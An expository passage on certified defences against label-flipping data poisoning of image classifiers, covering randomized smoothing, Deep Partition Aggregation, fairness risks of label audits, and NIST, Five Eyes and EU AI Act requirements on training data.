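A certified defence is a way of training the classifier that lets its owner prove, for an individual prediction, that no attacker could have changed that prediction by altering fewer than a certain number of labels. It doesn't involve looking for wrong labels.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, get this guarantee by adding random errors of their own. In the two-class version, imagine reversing each training label with probability q, training a classifier, and repeating this many times. The final answer is the one that most of the classifiers give. If a share p of them agree, then changing up to r of the original labels can't alter the answer, where

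r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q))), rounded down.

With 99% agreement, r is 19 when q = 40% but 0 when q = 10%, because the weaker noise can't hide even one deliberate change. But more noise also reduces agreement among the classifiers, so the owner has to balance the two effects. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many changes.

Training thousands of classifiers would take a lot of computation, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a simple linear model whose votes they could bound mathematically. In a test with 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish, an attacker could change over 99% of an ordinary classifier's predictions, each with at most 23 wrong labels. With their method, 81.3% of predictions were guaranteed to stay correct against the same number of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, it could guarantee correct answers for half of the test images even if 175 training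 labels (0.35% of them) were changed. The protection reduced accuracy in telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 to 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

Levine and Feizi (2020) reached higher numbers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by dividing the labels among many classifiers. Their approach resembles the learner by Hanneke and colleagues described earlier. Suppose the owner splits the labels into 1,000 parts and trains one classifier on each. For one picture, 620 classifiers vote "truck", 180 vote "deer" and the rest choose other classes.

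Each label belongs to only one part, so changing it can affect only one vote. The most damaging change turns a vote for "truck" into a vote for "deer", which narrows the lead by two. After 219 such changes, "truck" would still win by 401 to 399. One more could produce a tie, and the rule for ties might favour "deer". The prediction is therefore safe against any 219 label changes, whichever labels the attacker picks. In general, the guaranteed number is

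⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t)/2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Dividing the data leaves each classifier with very few labels. Levine and Feizi reduce the damage by first training a network on all the images, without their labels, and then using its representations in every classifier. This is safe because a dishonest annotator can't change the images. On CIFAR-10, the method gave the following results.

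| Parts | Labels per part | Clean accuracy | Label changes that half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 89.0% | 392 |

With 1,000 parts, each classifier alone was right only 75.8% of the time, but their combined vote was 89.0% accurate. Training the classifiers took about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting the network that produced the representations. The method did much worse if the attacker could also add or remove images. With 50 parts, accuracy was 70.2%, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood only nine additions or removals.

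*Deep Partition Aggregation* reports similar levels for other datasets. Half of the test images withstood 645 label changes among 60,000 handwritten digits and 176 among about 39,000 traffic signs. Telling 1s from 7s was an exception, as a specialised version of the method kept 95.5% accuracy even if an attacker changed 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (46%).

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool a model trained on clean data. The owner counts the votes on the picture with the trigger. If the lead is wide enough, the altered labels can't have caused the answer. FLIP reached a 95.3% success rate with one trigger by changing only 300 labels, so a guarantee against 392 changes would be useful. However, Levine and Feizi measured the 392 on ordinary images, and the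 vote may be closer on pictures with a trigger.

Newer methods are designed to give stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the training set more finely and uses each part to train several classifiers, assigned in a fixed pattern. Other methods draw random subsets of the data, so their guarantees hold only with a certain probability.

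For a typical purchase, the guarantees are still small. With 1,000 classifiers, even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1,000, so no prediction can be guaranteed against more than 500 label changes. An attacker who changes 2% of 50,000 labels makes 1,000 changes. Honest mistakes also count towards the limit if the owner wants to know whether fully correct labels would have given the same prediction. The crowd's CIFAR-10 labels still contained about 4,500 errors after majority voting.

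### Correct labels that look wrong

Most audits treat an unusual label as a suspicious one, so they can delete correct examples from small groups. In the neighbour test, Dey and Islam's standard rule deletes an image if more than half of its 20 neighbours have a different label. Suppose a group of ten unusual dogs looks more like cats than like other dogs. Each has at most nine neighbours from its own group, so at least 11 of its neighbours are labelled "cat". The rule would delete all ten, even though every label is correct.

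The same rule could miss a large group of consistent errors. If annotators label 200 images of white dogs "cat" and the network places those images close together, each has 20 neighbours with the same wrong label, so its score is zero and the owner keeps it. An audit could therefore remove the few correct labels for an unusual kind of input and keep hundreds of wrong ones for another.

Indirect evidence supports this concern. On ImageNet, 42% of a sample of the labels that confident learning flagged were correct. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that on CIFAR-10, the errors confident learning flagged didn't match those that people recognised. In the truck attack, the attacker changed only 1,500 labels, so at least 1,481 of the images that the DINOv2 audit deleted had labels the attacker hadn't changed. Overall accuracy still improved, but it could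 have done so even if the classifier got worse on a small group.

None of these experiments measured how deletion affects groups of people. An owner can reduce the risk by sending flagged examples to a second annotator, preferably one who knows the group concerned, and deleting only those the annotator finds mislabelled. An owner with records of group membership can also check whether any group's share of the deleted examples is larger than its share of the dataset.

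Certified defences can hurt small groups even when they delete no data. Suppose a group has 500 training images, and the owner divides the data at random into 1,000 parts and trains a classifier on each. About 61% of the parts will contain no labelled image from that group, so most of the classifiers voting on its members will have been trained without any labelled examples of it.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

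NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which is voluntary guidance, suggests defences against poisoned training data that include cleaning the data, training several models and combining their predictions by vote, and randomised smoothing. It describes attacks on chosen inputs as especially hard to prevent, and also recommends ordinary security measures against them, such as controlling who can change the data and recording where it came from.

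*AI Data Security* (2025), published by security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends that organisations use trusted sources, track the origin of their data, and use checksums and digital signatures to detect changes. Checksums and signatures can show that nobody altered a file of labels after the supplier signed it, but not that the labels were correct in the first place, so they don't protect against a dishonest supplier.

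Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires providers to use suitable practices for managing training data, including annotation, labelling and cleaning. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. For the system's intended purpose, the data must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors.

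The article sets no maximum noise rate and doesn't require any particular audit. Article 15 separately calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate. These duties fall on the provider of the system even if another company did the labelling. The Act requires technical documents that describe the labelling procedures and data-cleaning methods, so a provider who buys labels needs to find out from the supplier how its annotators worked.
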